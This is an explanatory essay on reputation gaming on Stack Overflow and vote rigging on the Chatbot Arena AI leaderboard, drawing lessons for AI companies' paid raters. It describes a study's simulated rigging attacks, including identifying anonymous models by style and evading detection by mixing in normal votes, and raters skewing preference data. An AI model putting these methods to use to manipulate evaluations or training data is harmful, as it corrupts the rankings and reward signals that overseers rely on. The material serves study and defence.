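Even without fraud, a high score can be a poor measure of how much someone knows. Wang and colleagues examined 93,053 users who had at least 1,000 points and had been registered for more than a year. Of these users, 78.5% had earned more than half their points from upvotes on their answers, and another 13.8% had earned most of theirs from upvotes on their questions.

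One user had 1,926 points after asking three questions and answering one, and 92% of those points came from a single question. Another user had 38,202 points, 89% of them from one question with 6,808 upvotes. Asking a question that thousands of programmers find useful is a contribution, but it doesn't show that the person could have answered it.

Answers are a better sign of expertise, but the points they earn are very uneven. For the median user, 35% of answers earned nothing, the best answer supplied 12% of their reputation, and the best five supplied 29%. One famous answer had earned at least 279,280 points, and only 105 users had total scores that high. Votes depend on how many people have a problem as well as how hard it was to solve, so a clear explanation of a common error can earn more than a brilliant solution to a rare one.

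Reputation was more informative among users with high scores. The share of points that users earned from answers rose with total reputation up to about 40,000 points, then levelled off. The first user to pass a million points had posted 34,077 answers.

Wang and colleagues suggest adding a v-index, the largest number v such that a user has v answers with at least v upvotes each. A user with one answer that has 5,000 upvotes gets 50,000 points from those votes but has a v-index of 1, while a user with twenty answers that have twenty upvotes each gets 4,000 points and has a v-index of 20. The measure would also limit small voting rings. An account can upvote a post only once, so a ring of five can't raise a member's v-index above 4 without votes from outsiders, however many posts its members write. A person with many accounts could still get around this limit.

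The study shows where points come from but doesn't compare reputation with an independent test of programming skill, so it can't show how well reputation or the v-index predicts who would give a correct answer. An AI company could check its own raters' reputation scores against audits.

### Legal ways to chase points

Votes in a voting ring don't reflect what the voters think of a post. Other users, without breaking any rule, collect sincere votes for work that takes little effort to produce.

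Suppose an easy question takes five minutes to answer and earns 10 points on average, while a hard one takes two hours and earns 60. A user who answers easy questions earns 120 points an hour, four times as many as one who answers hard ones. Speed helps too, because an early answer has more time to attract votes and may satisfy the person who asked before anyone else replies. Searching for suspicious votes won't find this behaviour, because the votes are genuine. To discourage it, the site would have to award more points for hard questions or fewer for easy ones.

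Editing posts for points lies close to the boundary between legitimate contribution and manipulation. Forum users complained about people who made trivial changes to other people's posts for two points each, which Mazloomzadeh and colleagues counted as fraud in the 2021 version of their paper. Stack Overflow limits a user's lifetime earnings from edits to 1,000 points, a cap that works without anyone having to judge the editor's motives. Only 0.2% of the users Wang and colleagues studied had earned most of their reputation from edits.

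Badges, which users receive for reaching set targets, also change how people work. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Yanovsky, Hoernle and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research which found that users contribute much more as they approach a badge and return to their usual level immediately afterwards. The paper contrasts this pattern with its own findings, so it may not describe every user. Where it does occur, a company that promotes raters after a run of good work may be measuring them at their most motivated, then giving them more authority just as their effort falls.

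Some badges reward specific feats, such as the Reversal badge, which goes to someone who writes a highly rated answer to a badly rated question. Forum users suspected that people were upvoting answers to terrible questions to help one another get the badge. A group can also downvote the question so that it qualifies.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite a study by Jan and colleagues of question-and-answer sites with financial rewards. Payments brought faster answers from experts but also led users to game the system aggressively for profit. These sites are closer to paid rating work than Stack Overflow, which rewards users with points.

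### Keeping the detection rules secret

Stack Overflow runs an automatic program every day to check for unusual voting. In its 2009 post *More Voting Anomalies*, the company announced that the program could now detect accounts that existed only to vote for or against someone, and that it would delete those accounts and cancel their votes. It would also cancel votes whose patterns were too far from the statistical norm. The company wouldn't explain how it identified these accounts or patterns, because it didn't want users "optimizing around the various checks".

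The argument for secrecy is strongest for numerical limits. If users knew how many votes for the same person would trigger a reversal, a ring could stay just below that number every day. Users who don't know the limit have to leave a safety margin, which reduces what they can gain.

Keeping the checks secret also means that an honest user who loses points may not learn what went wrong or be able to challenge the decision, and that outsiders can't measure how often the checks accuse innocent people. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, for example, had to use unexplained corrections as their ground truth.

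The detection method also doesn't stay completely secret, because users can see which points disappear and infer what the program detects. The 2009 policy made such experiments low-risk, because the company promised that "Nobody will be banned or penalized" and only reversed the votes. Suppose a false voting campaign earns 100 points and the site catches 90% of such campaigns. If the site only reverses the votes, the campaign still gains 10 points on average. If the site also deducted a further 100 points from everyone it caught, the campaign would lose 80 points on average.

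Moderators have since imposed heavier penalties. In 2016, a moderator deleted the account of a ring member who had contributed little else, but only warned the person's friends who had made more significant contributions. This leniency keeps useful people on the site, but it also means a good reputation can protect users from punishment. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that many suspected cheats were still active after repeated corrections, as many as 78 for one user.

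A site can tell users what behaviour it forbids while keeping the exact limits secret. Stack Overflow does roughly this in its help pages, where it explains that it reverses votes when one person votes on many of another's posts in a short period, but doesn't say how many. An AI company could likewise tell raters that it compares their work with their reviewers' habits without revealing what level of agreement it considers suspicious.

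### Voting on AI models

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one, a tie or neither. The site turns the votes into a score for each model using the Bradley–Terry formula, which companies also use for reward models. A high rank is valuable publicity, so a model's developer or supporters have a reason to cheat.

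Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated vote-rigging attacks on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models. They didn't submit false votes to the real site.

To promote a model directly, a cheating voter has to recognize its answers and vote for it whenever it appears. With more than 190 models on the site, a given model would appear in about 1% of pairs. Min and colleagues cite an estimate by Huang and colleagues that raising a low-ranked model by one place this way takes more than 10,000 interactions with the site, and raising a high-ranked one takes more than 20,000. Daily limits on votes from each internet address would make that slow.

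Their own attack uses votes on every pair, including pairs without the target model. Suppose the target ranks just below model C. If C appears against model D, a vote for D lowers C's score and helps the target overtake it. A vote for D over model E can also help if the target has often beaten D. The site calculates all the scores together, so raising D's score makes the target's past wins over D count for more and raises the target's score too.

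When the attacker knew which models were in each pair, 20,000 false votes raised the target by about ten places on average, or one place per 2,000 votes, compared with four places for direct promotion. Min and colleagues state that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a model's rank, which is plausible where neighbouring models are almost tied. But many of their tests used older or weaker models, including some that started around 92nd place. The top ranks, where publicity is most valuable, may be harder to change.

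They also tested less favourable conditions. The figures below show the number of places gained by the best version of direct promotion and by two versions of the attack that uses every pair, one requiring the full voting history and the other only the public scores.

| Condition | Direct promotion | Voting on every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 other votes arrive too | 5 | 9–10 |
| 100,000 other votes arrive too | 4 | 8–10 |
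| The attacker can't identify the models in half the pairs | 3 | 4–6 |
| The target never appears | 0 | 5–6 |

Adding 100,000 votes from other users hardly weakened the attack. These votes far outnumbered the 20,000 false ones, but they were few compared with the 1.5 million already in the calculation, so they didn't change the scores much.

Hiding the models' names didn't stop the attack either, because models have recognizable writing styles. The researchers trained a program to identify 25 models from their answers, and it was right about 79% of the time on new prompts. They also collected answers to unfamiliar prompts from three models through Chatbot Arena itself, and the program correctly identified 22 to 30 of every 30. In a more realistic simulation with the 25 models, the attacker had to rely on the program. The stronger version of the attack gained an average of five places, and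 the version with only public scores gained three.

### Defences against vote rigging

Min and colleagues told the site's operators about the threat in September 2024, several months before publishing. The operators already checked for unusual voting and automated activity, and they discarded votes if an answer revealed which model had written it. The researchers tested three further defences.

Suspending users who repeatedly cast the same kind of vote removed 80% of the gain from a simple form of direct promotion, in which the voter abstains whenever the target is absent. This worked even when the limit was 100 identical votes in a row, but an attacker can avoid the check by varying those votes.

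Comparing each user's votes with normal voting patterns caught more attacks, including the stronger version of voting on every pair. When the simulated attacker added about 20% normal votes, detection accuracy fell to 20% and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. The version that uses only public scores was hard to detect even without the added normal votes.

The researchers also tried discarding individual votes against any model that the current scores gave more than a 70% chance of winning. This helps when an attacker spreads votes over many accounts, but attacks on every pair still gained six or seven places.

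This filter would also distort an honest ranking. Suppose the scores give model A a 75% chance of beating model B. If the scores are right, a quarter of honest voters will prefer B, and the filter discards all their votes. The remaining new votes all favor A, so the gap between A and B grows even though nobody's opinion has changed. If the scores are wrong, the filter also discards the evidence that could correct them. The reputation filter in Community Notes has a similar weakness, because it scores raters against results that may be wrong.

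### What carries over to paid raters

An AI company has more control over its raters than either website has over its visitors. Identity checks make it harder for one person to run dozens of accounts, though they don't stop real people, such as classmates or colleagues, from colluding.

Members of a Stack Overflow ring can also go straight to one another's posts. A company can prevent this by assigning reviews at random if the pool of qualified reviewers is large enough.

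Random assignment also makes detection easier. On Stack Overflow, two people may often answer each other because they work on the same subject. That can't explain unusual patterns in a company that assigns reviews at random, and the company can see every verdict, which outside researchers can't. Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of work overall but all fifty pieces from one rater. If that rater's work were no better than average, this would happen by chance about once in 70,000 cases. The rater may be very good, so the company should ask a second reviewer to judge the same work before accusing anyone.

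Public vote totals let colluders check whether a partner has kept their side of a bargain. A company can hide individual verdicts from raters, so colluders have to trust one another. This protection is weaker when a rater's approval rate or pay reveals the verdict, but raters often need that information to learn from their mistakes or appeal.

Losing points on Stack Overflow may hurt a user's pride or career prospects, but a paid rater who loses the job loses income immediately. This gives a company a stronger deterrent against cheating, though the pay also attracts people who would never cheat for points.

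Hiding model names gives a company little protection against raters who want to influence its model. A voter who wants to change a model's ranking on Chatbot Arena has to work out which answers that model wrote, but a rater who wants a model to recommend a certain drug only has to see which answers recommend it.

Such a rater also supplies a much larger share of the votes. The 20,000 false votes in the main simulation amounted to about 1.3% of the votes already in the calculation. If a company collects its comparisons equally from 100 raters, each supplies 1%, so one rater using a single account has about as large a share of the data as the whole simulated campaign. However, rankings are unusually easy to disturb when neighbouring models are nearly tied, and it would take a larger share of false votes to change which of two clearly different answers a reward model scores higher.
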